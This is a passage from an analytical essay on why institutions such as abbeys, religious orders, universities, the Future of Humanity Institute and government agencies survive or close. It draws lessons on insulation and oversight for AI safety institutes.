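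The dates of closure give some evidence that visitation helped. Of the 40 closures that Rost and colleagues attribute to agency problems, 36 came before 1600 and only two between 1600 and 1800. At the earlier rate, about nine houses would have failed in those two centuries. The new congregations may explain part of the decline, but the Reformation had already eliminated many weak houses. As in the earlier example of fragile and sturdy organizations, this can lower the group's failure rate without any single house improving. The region's Catholic rulers had also become strong supporters of the surviving houses.

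The closures by outside force are the hardest to interpret. Almost all 79 came in two waves. The first was during the Reformation, when Protestant rulers closed monasteries and took their property. The dukes of Württemberg turned several of their abbeys into Protestant schools. Nineteen of the forced closures came between 1525 and 1563, a few of them by rebellious peasants. The second wave was the secularization of the early nineteenth century, when governments seized church property. German princes had lost land west of the Rhine to France, and in 1803 they agreed to compensate themselves with Church lands. Nearly 70 of the abbeys in the study were open in 1801. By 1812 rulers had closed 57 of them permanently or for decades, and most of the rest were in Switzerland.

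An average risk of 0.18% a year therefore describes almost no actual year. The danger from outside was close to zero for centuries, and then more than four in five abbeys closed within about a decade. No founder could have learned of that danger by studying the abbeys' previous two hundred years.

Rost and colleagues argue that these closures happened regardless of how well the monks managed their houses. They concede that excessive wealth may have contributed to the secularization, and a loss of reputation to the closures in the Reformation, but they still classify the closures as external. This classification matters a great deal because, if the monks' own conduct contributed to all 79 closures, agency problems would have played a part in the end of 79% of the foundations instead of 26%. The true figure must lie somewhere between, and the boundary is unclear even in their own data. They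 attribute the closure of St Gall in 1805 to mismanagement because the abbey had insisted on its old political privileges, although the government closed it.

The abbeys' wealth probably did them more harm than bad behaviour in 1803, since princes seized strict and lax houses alike. Land, their main protection against bad abbots and bad harvests, also gave rulers a reason to close them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the Benedictine system other organizations can use. *Monastic Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) argues that public institutions should rely more on their members' motivation and on internal control, and less on incentives borrowed from business. *Sustainability for Centuries* (Feldbauer-Durstmüller, Sandberger and Neulinger, 2019), a study of Austrian abbeys, is sceptical about copying monastic practices directly. That scepticism seems right, at least for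 the vote, because monks vote on the place where they will spend the rest of their lives, whereas civil servants can resign and may hope for a job in the industry they regulate.

### What visitors find and what they miss

Visitation looks easier to transfer because it does not depend on lifelong vows. The most detailed study of it is *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014). They sent a questionnaire to Catholic religious communities for men in Austria, Germany and Switzerland between November 2009 and April 2010, and 96 communities gave complete answers.

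The procedure is similar across the orders. The superiors announce the visit in advance and sometimes send a questionnaire. The visitors then talk privately with the head of the house and with every member, take part in community life, and check the accounts. They discuss their report first with the head and then with everyone. A visit to a community of about a dozen members takes three to seven days. In some orders, a delegation returns months later to check on progress. The average interval between visits ranges from 1.2 years among the Jesuits to 5.3 among the Benedictines.

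Some heads of houses also think visitors should give more weight to finances, and others to whether members keep the rules and how they live together. Inauen and colleagues compared these two groups of communities on two measures of failure. The first was sexual abuse, based on the 2010 press reports about the German-speaking Church. They counted only cases that suggested a failure of the whole community and left out crimes by lone offenders. The second measure added serious rule breaches that the heads of houses had reported themselves, such as broken vows or wasted assets.

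| Feature of visitations | Odds of reported abuse | Odds of abuse or another serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on rules and community life, not finances | 0.03 times as high (weak evidence) | 0.12 times as high (strong evidence) |
| Each extra year between visits | 3.4 times as high (weak evidence) | No clear difference |
| Visitors also support members and their sense of identity | 0.11 times as high (weak evidence) | 0.05 times as high (fairly strong evidence) |

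These very large effect estimates could be far off, because only 14 communities had abuse cases and the full model used twelve characteristics to explain them. In the same model, the odds of reported abuse in German communities are 65 times those in Swiss ones, a gap that is hard to attribute to anything but chance and press attention. Also, much of the abuse revealed in 2010 was decades old, so the visitation practices of 2009 could not have prevented it.

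The most worrying possibility is that close-knit communities hide their failures better. Inauen and colleagues acknowledge that victims may be less willing to accuse a community they still feel obliged to. If so, a house whose visitors concentrate on community spirit could have fewer reported cases but just as much abuse. Every community in the study also had some form of visitation, so the results concern which kind works better and cannot show that any visitation is better than none.

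Visitation did not stop monks at several schools attached to English Benedictine abbeys from abusing children over many years. Laurence Soper, an abbot at Ealing, was himself an abuser. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), a public inquiry in England and Wales, concluded in *The Roman Catholic Church (EBC) Case Study* that visitations had "little if any practical effect" on protecting children.

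IICSA's earlier *Ampleforth and Downside (English Benedictine Congregation case study) Investigation Report* makes the reasons fairly clear. The head of the congregation, the abbot president, led a visitation of each house for a few days about every four years. He came from among the ruling abbots and had no power to run another abbot's house. He depended on the monks to tell him what was wrong, so those who wanted to protect a colleague or the abbey's reputation could do so by keeping quiet during the visit. He could order changes after finding a serious failure but seldom did. The schools had their own governors and were outside his formal authority.

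Peers know what a well-run house looks like, and their hosts trust them, so they are good at noticing a lazy abbot or a quarrelling community. They are much worse at finding faults that the whole profession tolerates or does not understand. Since 2013 the English congregation has required each visitation to include a report on child protection by someone with no ties to the order. Peer inspectors of AI safety institutes would have the same weakness if they all came from the same few laboratories as their hosts.

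### Reform by breaking away

When an entire order drifted from its rule, visitors from the same order were of little use, because they had drifted too. Medieval reformers usually responded by leaving. The Cistercian order began this way in 1098, when Robert, the abbot of Molesme in Burgundy, took about twenty monks into the woods at Cîteaux to live by the Rule more strictly than his abbey did.

Their successors built a system to keep new houses from drifting in turn. Each abbey sent out monks to found daughter houses, and the founding abbey's abbot inspected each one every year. All the abbots also met annually at Cîteaux in a general chapter, which made common rules and could punish abbots who broke them. The Benedictines of the time had no such assembly, and in 1215 the Church extended a version of the model to other monks.

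The system was very successful at spreading a uniform way of life across Europe, and this success made the order wealthy. *Religious Orders as Transnational Networks of the Catholic Church* describes the Cistercians' network of farming estates and urban markets as the first international company. The founders had refused to live on rents and tithes, but by the thirteenth century many abbeys accepted both. Distance kept some abbots from attending the general chapter regularly. From the late Middle Ages, popes and kings also gave many abbeys to absentee abbots who drew the income and ignored the Rule. The chapter could discipline an abbot, but it could do little against the king who had appointed him. In the seventeenth century the order split over strictness again, and the stricter wing, now known as the Trappists, became a separate order in 1892.

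The Franciscans went through the same process faster. Francis of Assisi's rule of 1223 forbade his friars to own property, even in common. Within decades they were using large churches and houses that legally belonged to the pope. In 1318, inquisitors at Marseille burned four friars who had protested. A quieter movement, the Observants, began in 1368 when Paoluccio Trinci obtained permission to live by the original rule in a remote Italian hermitage. The Observants grew until they outnumbered the rest, and in 1517 Pope Leo X divided the order in two.

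Eight years later an Observant friar, Matteo da Bascio, decided that the Observants had also become lax. He left his friary, and his followers became the Capuchins. Their former superiors tried to have them arrested as runaways. The new group nearly ended in 1542, when its head, Bernardino Ochino, fled to Geneva and became a Protestant. The pope considered abolishing the Capuchins and barred them from preaching for a time. They could not found houses outside Italy until 1574.

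| Breakaway | What it restored | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cistercians, 1098 | Strict observance of the Benedictine Rule, with yearly inspection | Molesme lost its abbot and some of its most committed monks, and the pope had to order Robert back; long quarrels with older abbeys followed |
| Franciscan Observants, 1368 | Poverty as Francis's rule required it | A century and a half of conflict over houses and authority, then permanent division |
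| Capuchins, 1525 | Stricter poverty and a simpler life | Pursuit by their own superiors and near-abolition within twenty years |

In each case the organization that had drifted carried on much as before, but without the members who cared most about reforming it. The founding purpose survived in the wider family of houses because someone was free to start again from the same written rule. This fits Hannan and Freeman's argument that populations of organizations change mainly as new ones replace old ones, although here the old ones often survived. Evennett, a historian of the Counter-Reformation, observed that Catholicism's great formative periods brought both reforms of existing orders and new orders. Competition between orders may have helped, since a lax order that loses recruits to a strict one has a reason to improve.

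Reform without a split was possible too, usually with strong outside backing. In 1418 Duke Albert V of Austria installed monks from the strict Italian house of Subiaco at the abbey of Melk, and visitors then carried its customs to other abbeys. According to Austria-Forum's *Benediktiner*, this Melk Reform reinvigorated the Benedictine spirit in Austria. It avoided the drawbacks of a separate order, but it needed a ruler who wanted stricter monks.

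In the 1780s the Austrian ruler Emperor Joseph II closed hundreds of monasteries, judging them by their usefulness to society. "Praying alone was no longer enough," according to *The question of utility*. Houses that ran schools or parishes were more likely to be spared. Survival changed the purpose of the remaining abbeys. By the nineteenth century, Schachenmayr writes, most Austrian Cistercians were parish priests who lived outside their monasteries, and the abbeys had lost much of their monastic identity.

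### Two orders that popes abolished

A religious order with a narrow purpose may finish its work. igNation's *In Response to “Surviving Catastrophe”* (2014), a post on a Canadian Jesuit blog, describes a medieval order that built bridges and faded away once it had built enough. It credits the long lives of the Benedictines, Franciscans and Jesuits partly to their broader purpose of spreading the Christian message. A broad purpose is harder to complete, but many orders with equally broad purposes have died out. The psychologist and Jesuit Raymond Hostie, who studied the life cycles of religious orders, estimated that they typically last 250 to 350 years.

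Hostie's own order, the Jesuits, nearly ended after 233 years. The pope approved the order in 1540, and by the mid-eighteenth century it ran hundreds of schools and had more than 20,000 members. It was unusually centralized, with a superior general in Rome and a special vow of obedience to the pope. The Jesuits' influence made them enemies at court, and Portugal, France and Spain expelled them between 1759 and 1767. Under pressure from those monarchies, Pope Clement XIV abolished the order in July 1773.

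The order of suppression took effect in each place only when the local bishop formally announced it to the Jesuits there. Catherine the Great of Russia had recently acquired part of Poland, with about 200 Jesuits and their schools, and she forbade the announcement. As a non-Catholic, she did not have to obey the pope, and she wanted the schools to stay open. Frederick the Great of Prussia also kept Jesuit teachers at work for a few years.

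Even with protection, the remaining Jesuits would have died out without new members. They survived because they opened a novitiate at Polotsk in 1780, where they could train recruits under the old rules. They elected a head in 1782, and former Jesuits elsewhere began to affiliate with them. Pope Pius VII recognized the Russian branch in 1801 and restored the order everywhere in 1814, when it had about 600 members. It had lost most of its schools and property, but it still had its constitutions and men who had lived by them. By the time Russia expelled the Jesuits in 1820, they no longer needed its protection.

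The Knights Templar had been just as international. They formed around 1119 to protect pilgrims in the Holy Land, and donors gave them estates across Europe to pay for it. After the last major crusader city, Acre, fell in 1291, they kept the estates but had little of that work left to do. In October 1307 King Philip IV of France, who was badly short of money, arrested the Templars in his kingdom and had many of them tortured into confessing heresy. Pope Clement V then told other rulers to arrest them, and in 1312 he dissolved the order and assigned most of its property to a rival, the Knights Hospitaller.

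Having houses in many countries saved the Jesuits because one ruler wanted their work and had no reason to obey the pope. It helped the Templars much less. Every ruler ordered to arrest them was Catholic, most could hope to gain from their lands, and few still needed their soldiers. The exceptions were the kings of Portugal and Aragon, who still used military orders against Muslim powers. They put Templar property into new orders, Christ and Montesa, which continued the Templars' work under closer royal control. In Portugal, many of the knights joined the new order.

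## Self-government and changing functions in universities

Unlike abbeys, the first universities had no land to support them. In the twelfth century, students and teachers gathered in cities such as Bologna and Paris and held classes in rented rooms. The universities outlasted their first members partly because they were organized as corporations, a legal form that most large organizations still use.

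### The corporation

A corporation is a body that the law treats as a single person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and make rules for its members in its own name, even as its members change. If five teachers buy a house together as individuals, each teacher's fifth passes to their heirs at death, and the house may eventually belong to strangers. A corporation prevents this by owning the house itself, so no member has a share to bequeath.

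The Latin word *universitas* meant any corporation, including a craftsmen's guild. At Bologna the corporation consisted mainly of students, and at Paris of masters. These corporations elected their own heads, tried many of their members' legal cases, and granted degrees that in principle entitled the holder to teach at any university.

Universities received their privileges from authorities who competed with one another. Emperor Frederick I exempted travelling scholars from local courts in 1158, and the French king did much the same for Paris in 1200. Popes often took a university's side against the local bishop, who would otherwise have supervised it. Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2022) argue in *State-Building and the Origin of Universities in Europe, 800-1800* that universities arose because the Church and secular rulers competed. The Church had a near monopoly on training legal and theological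 experts, and rulers needed experts of their own.

*Universities*, an encyclopedia survey, calls the right to strike or leave town a university's most important safeguard. In 1229 soldiers killed several students in Paris after a tavern brawl. When the masters got no redress, they stopped lecturing, and most left the city for about two years. Henry III invited them to England. In 1231 Pope Gregory IX settled the dispute by confirming the university's right to make its own rules and to suspend lectures if anyone wronged its members. About twenty years earlier, scholars fleeing a similar conflict in Oxford had started a university at Cambridge.

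The threat to leave worked because the masters owned almost nothing in Paris, while the city's landlords and shopkeepers depended on them. The threat weakened as universities acquired colleges and land they could not take with them.

In some countries a corporation could also defend itself against the state in court. In 1816 New Hampshire passed laws to turn Dartmouth College into a state university. Three years later the US Supreme Court ruled that Dartmouth's charter was a contract, which the state could not rewrite on its own.

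### Kerr's count and the universities that closed

The best-known evidence that universities last comes from Clark Kerr, who ran the University of California from 1958 to 1967. In the most quoted version, about 85 institutions founded in the Western world by 1520 still exist, and about 70 of them are universities. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* gives the figures as 75 and 60. Either way, universities make up about four-fifths of the total.

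That share depends heavily on what Kerr counted. He counted each university separately but treated the Catholic Church as one institution, although it contains abbeys and bishoprics older than any university. Engelberg Abbey and Winchester College, an English school that dates from 1382, would each qualify for the list. If it included every such abbey, school and bishopric, universities would probably be a small minority.

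Kerr's count also leaves out universities that did not survive. Palencia, which the king of Castile founded in about 1212, faded away within decades. Henry III licensed a university at Northampton in 1261 and closed it four years later, partly to protect Oxford.

The figure of 60 or 70 survivors, out of the 79 universities Europe had at the end of the fifteenth century, almost certainly includes universities that closed and later reopened. France abolished more than a dozen medieval universities during the Revolution, and Cologne, Mainz, Trier, Erfurt and Louvain all closed between 1797 and 1816. Those closures alone would leave about 60 of the 79 with an unbroken history, and there were other closures.

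The historian Christophe Charle, in the encyclopedia survey's section on the nineteenth century, describes a series of laws that abolished France's old colleges and faculties between December 1789 and February 1795, though many histories date the abolition to 1793. France Universités' *The history of universities in France* puts the number of abolished universities at 22. Napoleon placed the faculties that replaced them under a central administration with no local self-government. A law grouped the faculties into universities again only in 1896, with elected councils and some control over their budgets. The University of Toulouse, which dates from 1229, therefore has a gap of about a century in its history.

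Charle counts 35 universities in Germany in 1789, of which 18 disappeared in the revolutionary period. The History of Economic Thought Website puts the starting figure at more than 40, with only about half remaining by the 1820s. Princes had founded many of them for prestige, and some had too few students to keep going. A few closures were closer to mergers. In 1811, for example, Prussia closed the university at Frankfurt an der Oder and moved what was left to Breslau, according to the list *18th Century German Universities*.

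Europe had 143 active universities in 1790, so the French and German closures removed about 28% of them within roughly thirty years. As with the abbeys, most of the risk fell in one short period, and a charter gave little protection against a government that could change the law behind it. German universities still did better than the abbeys in those years, probably because the new governments needed lawyers, doctors and officials much more than monks.

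A charter doesn't guarantee funding either. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that only one in five American colleges created before the Civil War survived, though the true failure rate was probably lower than that implies. His figure appears to come from a 1932 count by Donald Tewksbury, which included colleges that obtained a charter but never taught anyone. The historian Colin Burke later found far fewer failures among colleges that had opened. Hofstadter blamed the failures on competition between denominations and between towns, which had scattered tiny, poorly funded colleges across the country.

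### From training clergy to research

The universities that survived now do very different work. Medieval universities prepared men for careers in the Church, law and medicine. Even in the seventeenth century, much scientific research happened outside them. Good Science Project's *Unbundling the University, Part 3* estimates that perhaps fewer than a quarter of the first members of the Royal Society, London's scientific academy, had ties to a university.

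By then, self-government had become part of the problem. Some professors treated their posts as hereditary property, and small groups of insiders controlled rich colleges. Oxford and Cambridge had income from their land whether or not they taught well, and they stagnated for most of the eighteenth century. Change came largely from outside. Under pressure from Parliament, both universities opened to non-Anglican and female students in the 1870s. Their colleges also gradually let teachers marry, so that university teaching could become a career instead of a step toward a post in the Church.

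In Germany, the University of Berlin, which Prussia founded in 1810, became the model for combining teaching with research, although Charle notes that research was a minor part of its work at first. German student numbers barely changed between 1830 and the mid-1860s, then rose about fivefold to 61,000 by 1914. The number studying theology halved between 1830 and 1914, so theology's share of students fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. Mass education came later still, and French public universities now teach about 2 million students.

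Kerr knew about these changes. In his history of the university, which González summarizes, the institution declined in the early modern period and revived in nineteenth-century Germany once it took up research. American universities then added practical service to society. If Kerr is right, universities owe much of their long survival to their willingness to take on new work.

Some of this change was open and deliberate, so it does not count as mission drift. Parliament debated what Oxford and Cambridge were for, and Prussia set the University of Berlin's purpose when founding it. But many American colleges founded by churches lost their religious purpose without anyone deciding that they should.

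### How Vanderbilt stopped being Methodist

One of the best-documented cases is Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, which the Catholic theologian James Burtchaell examined in *The Decline and Fall of the Christian College*, a 1991 essay in the journal First Things. Southern Methodists drew up plans for a university in 1872, but their fundraisers spent more than they collected and their bishops declined to sponsor it. The project went ahead because one bishop, Holland McTyeire, persuaded the shipping and railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt to give $500,000.

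At Vanderbilt's insistence, McTyeire became president of the university's board, and he chose the professors himself. He hired some from other denominations but turned down one candidate who was said to lean towards evolution. While he ran the university, its ties to the Church depended mostly on his judgement.

James Kirkland, a Methodist layman who became chancellor in 1893, wanted the best scholars he could get. In 1901 the board agreed that Methodists should have preference among equally good candidates. Three years later Kirkland proposed a Baptist as dean of the arts and sciences department. A bishop objected that 11 of the department's 19 teachers and all but one of the university's deans were already non-Methodists. When Kirkland told the board he would resign, it gave in and resolved to hire the most competent scholars "of unquestioned loyalty to Christ", a standard that did not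 mention Methodism.

Vanderbilt also had financial reasons to loosen its ties to the Church. The Church had promised it $300,000 from a fundraising drive and delivered less than a tenth of that. Andrew Carnegie was offering $10 million for professors' pensions, but only at colleges without denominational ties. Several other colleges, including Bowdoin and Dickinson, loosened their ties to qualify.

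In 1905 Kirkland had the board change its bylaws. The bishops, who now numbered 13, had all held seats by right. Under the new bylaws only five could serve, and the board would choose them. The bishops eventually sued and won at trial. In 1914 the Tennessee Supreme Court reversed the decision, mainly because the Church had never given the university significant money and had not used its supervisory powers for thirty years. The Church then gave up even the limited role the court had left it. Religious customs such as compulsory chapel continued for about a generation.

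Kirkland thought that a university free of the bishops would be more authentically Christian, and he had a respectable academic reason for each step he took. The bishops had a formal right to supervise him, but they had not used it for decades, and when they finally tried, their inaction counted as evidence against them. A founder or legislature that wants to hold a body to its mission probably needs to use its powers occasionally and provide enough of the funding that the body does not need other patrons.

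Burtchaell was not a neutral observer. *Rest not in peace*, a review in The Christian Century, calls his later book on the subject angry, though it hardly disputes that anger suits his thesis that Christian colleges squandered their inheritance. He also picked Vanderbilt because it showed the pattern so clearly, so it is a poor guide to how common the pattern was. His figures for other universities are more useful. Clergy held nearly half the seats on Harvard's Board of Overseers before the reforms of the late nineteenth century, but only one by 1894. Yale's board consisted entirely of ministers until 1905, but by 1920 they held only four of its 11 seats. Drift was not inevitable, though, since colleges such as Wheaton and Calvin have kept a strong religious identity.

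### An institute inside a university

A university's charter protects the university but does little for the departments and institutes inside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival and other long-term questions. The institute began with three years of funding and lasted 19 years. It was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, so it could not hire anyone or accept a grant without going through the university.

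The Future of Humanity Institute had plenty of money when its troubles became serious. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. But the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, so much of the grant was never spent. Researchers left and the institute could not replace them. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

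*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. By 2022 the institute could no longer update its website. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, also blames the institute for investing too little in its relationship with the faculty and for misjudging how its messages would come across.

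The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), found irritation on both sides. Staff travelled without filing risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay for a visitor's SIM card that the institute had forgotten to cancel. The institute had grown larger than its host and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared more about ideas that might change the world. In 2021 a senior researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned and told Bostrom in a letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

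The faculty's reasons are hard to judge because its chair declined to comment and most available accounts come from the institute's former staff. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The university had suspended him in 2023 over a racist email he wrote in 1996, then cleared him. It told him the email played no part in the closure.

Fitting in better might not have been enough. Ough mentioned the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group at Oxford, as a comparable body that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. That institute closed in July 2025 after seven years, and its closing statement gives no reason. University College London has also shut an institute of this kind, its Institute of Advanced Studies, after about ten years, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*.

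The masters of Paris could leave town and take the university with them. The Future of Humanity Institute's staff discussed leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics faculty, but they valued the Oxford name and none of the plans worked out. The institute's AI governance group, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions of the faculty that housed the institute, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other former staff took the institute's research to AI companies, government agencies and new nonprofits, so much of the work continued after the institute closed. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

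Any body housed inside a larger one is exposed in the same way. Outside funding helps little if the host controls hiring, and a host that wants to close the body can let its staff contracts run out. The body should negotiate before moving in, while the host still wants the money and prestige. The agreement should settle who can hire, who can spend outside grants, and whether the body can leave with its staff and funds. Someone senior then has to maintain relations with the host, even when that takes time away from the work. AI safety institutes inside ministries have less bargaining power than a university institute because they usually cannot leave.

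## Legal protection of government agencies from new governments

A government agency cannot leave the government it belongs to, so its founders have to protect it in advance, through the law that creates it and the source of its money. Political scientists call this protection "insulation", meaning legal and financial arrangements that make it harder for current politicians to direct, defund or abolish a public body. Most of the statistical evidence comes from the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down one of the main forms of insulation in June 2026.

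### How insulation works

Legislators usually insulate an agency because they expect later governments to want something different. In the 1930s Senator Harry Truman argued that an independent commission should regulate America's waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football". *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) describes two theories of why legislators do this. One is that a coalition that fears losing power wants its policy to outlast it. The other is that rival politicians can strike a bargain only if each gives up the means to undo it later. The difficulty for both theories is that a new majority that can pass laws can also repeal the protections.

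The simplest protection is a statute. If a president or minister creates an agency by order, a successor can end it the same way. Ending an agency that has its own statute generally requires a new law, which in the United States means winning votes in both chambers of Congress and getting the president's signature. For most of the period from 1945 to 1984, presidents could avoid this requirement by sending Congress a reorganization plan, which took effect unless Congress stopped it in time. Congress responded by exempting some agencies from these plans.

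Fixed terms let officials stay in office when the government changes, and staggered terms open only a few seats at a time. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). One term ends every two years, so a new president would wait about seven years to appoint a majority if nobody left early. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms, so a majority would take about three or four years. But officials often leave early. Lewis cites research finding that new presidents typically needed only about two years to win control of the National Labor Relations Board by filling seats.

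A fixed term does very little to protect an official if the president can dismiss them at any time. Many US statutes therefore allow removal only "for cause", which usually means neglect of duty or misconduct and does not include a disagreement over policy.

To change the direction of an agency run by a board, a new government must replace several people. Congress often also limits how many board members may belong to one party. At the FTC, the limit is three of the five commissioners, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Lewis argues that a board without such rules adds little, because members whom the president can dismiss at will are only slightly more independent than a single head.

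The last group of protections concerns funding. An agency that depends on appropriations needs the legislature's consent every year to keep operating. Income from fees or an industry levy avoids that, but it increases the risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The legislature can also change the arrangement. In 2010 Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so that it would not need appropriations. In 2025 Congress cut the cap by nearly half.

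### Whether agencies die

For decades most political scientists believed that government agencies almost never die. The best evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies he listed had ended. This exaggerates their durability, because agencies founded after 1923 were counted only if they still existed in 1973. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15% had ended by 1973, which is still a risk of only about 0.3% a year, or a half-life of roughly 210 years.

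Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists agencies the government has ended, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The sample left out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had ended (59%, though the article gives 62%). The agencies had existed for a total of 6,550 years, so the risk of ending was about 3.8% a year and the half-life was about 18 years. This rate was more than ten times that of Kaufman's 1923 group.

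Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose the sample. If agencies had a half-life of 18 years, about four in five of those founded in 1930 would have closed before 1973 and appeared in neither of Kaufman's lists. Kaufman also looked only at agencies in executive departments, which may be safer than independent agencies. Lewis's sample is more recent, and presidents and department heads created more than half of the agencies in it without a statute.

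How often agencies die depends partly on what counts as a death. Lewis treated an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if most of its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Four narcotics agencies ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, although federal drug enforcement was expanding at the time. Lewis acknowledges that an agency's functions nearly always pass to another agency. As with the company mergers, the work continued under a new structure after a large share of these deaths. Lewis argues that structure still matters because it determines which politicians can influence the work.

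### Political turnover and age

To find out why agencies end, Lewis recorded each year whether the party that held the presidency or the House of Representatives when an agency began still held it. Having a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised its risk of ending by about 67%. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, since the agency's opponents then had fewer people to persuade. Creating an agency by statute roughly halved its risk of ending.

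Agencies were at greatest risk when one party had created them while in full control and the other party later took full control. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages. Effects in this kind of model multiply, so the published estimates instead imply that the risk when the opposing party has full control is about 2.8 times the risk when the founding party has it, and nearly five times the risk under a divided government in which neither the House nor the presidency has changed hands.

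*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) used most of the same data to estimate how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. Politicians who create an agency do not know whether it will be competent or loyal, and they learn mainly from rare events such as scandals and visible failures. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait for evidence. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that the risk would start low, rise as politicians identified the bad agencies, and then fall because most of the remaining agencies had a good record.

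The 398 agencies in their sample, which excluded temporary ones, broadly fit this pattern. The timing of the peak is less certain. Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion, and in their most flexible model the second year is about as dangerous as the fifth. On any of these estimates, an AI safety institute founded in 2023 is now in or approaching its most dangerous years.

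They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government ran a large deficit. They attribute this to the upfront cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay, relocation and concessions to its supporters. The result weakened when they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year. Still, it suggests that hostile politicians are a greater threat to agencies than a shortage of money, even though those politicians often give saving money as their reason.

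### Which protections go with longer lives

In the 2004 article, Lewis estimated the effect of each protection separately, using 416 agencies and controlling for each agency's function and size and whether it was temporary. His estimates convert into the following multiples of an agency's expected lifetime.

| Feature | Expected lifetime, compared with a similar agency without it | Strength of the evidence |
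|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 1.6 times as long | Good |
| Exemption from reorganization plans | 12 times as long | Very uncertain, since only one exempt agency ended |
| Freedom from the president's normal budget review | 4.1 times as long | Good, from 39 agencies |
| Fixed terms | 1.5 times as long | Weak, from 59 agencies |
| Limits on party membership | 3.2 times as long | Fairly good, from 23 agencies |
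| A board or commission in charge | Half as long | Good |

The result for boards is surprising because founders often choose a board to make an agency independent. Lewis suggests that boards are easier targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient. Fixed terms and a party limit more than offset this disadvantage. If we multiply the estimates, a board with both would last about 2.5 times as long as an agency with a single head and neither protection.

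Lewis did not test fees separately. Agencies that finance themselves through sales, the closest comparison, lasted no longer than others, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Fixed terms and party limits lengthen an agency's life even though they don't make it legally harder to abolish. Lewis argues that they do so by keeping the agency's decisions close to what the typical member of Congress wants, since Congress rarely abolishes an agency it likes. Congress's views also change more slowly than the president's, because the presidency can switch parties in a single election.

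Another explanation is that Congress gives the strongest protection to the work it cares about most, and would have kept those agencies anyway. Lewis accounted for whether an agency regulated or judged cases, and for divided government at its founding, but had no measure of how strongly interest groups supported the agency. Agencies with one protection also tend to have others, which makes it hard to separate the effects. The estimates are reasonable evidence that insulated agencies last longer, but much weaker evidence of how much any one protection contributes.

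### Agencies under a parliamentary government

In the United States, the legal protection of agencies depends on laws being hard to pass. In a parliamentary system, the government normally controls a majority in the legislature, so it can repeal an agency's statute whenever it is willing to spend the time. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that an agency's founders in such systems have to rely on other methods, such as delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and organizing the people who receive them.

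British executive agencies have even less protection. These units of a ministry, such as those that run driving tests, have their own chief executives, but ministers can generally close them without an act of Parliament. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied their survival between 1989 and 2012 and concluded that politics mattered more than performance. A good record therefore seems to offer little protection against a minister who wants to make a visible change. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

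Governments have also abolished bodies created by statute. In 2010 a new coalition government reviewed 901 British public bodies and announced that it would abolish 192 and merge another 118 into 57. The following year, Parliament passed a law that let ministers abolish or merge many statutory bodies by order, a shorter parliamentary process than passing a new act. The Audit Commission, which had overseen the audit of local councils since 1983, closed in 2015 under a separate act.

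Under the review, a body could stay at arm's length from ministers if it performed a technical function, needed political impartiality, or needed independence to establish facts. A body that tests AI models could make a good case on all three grounds. But the government judged its own bodies against these tests, and only after agreeing that their work was worth doing. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics, was on the list of bodies to break up until ministers changed their minds after a consultation.

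### The Office of Technology Assessment

An agency's opponents can sometimes shut it down without repealing its statute. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. The OTA was well insulated by the usual standards. It had its own statute, a director with a six-year term, and a governing board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. As part of the legislative branch, it was also outside the president's budget review.

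The OTA published more than 700 reports, some of which made the agency enemies. In the 1980s its analysts doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence system would work. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the agency's expansion into areas such as health care, which they thought were outside its original charter. The Democrats who controlled Congress tolerated the expansion.

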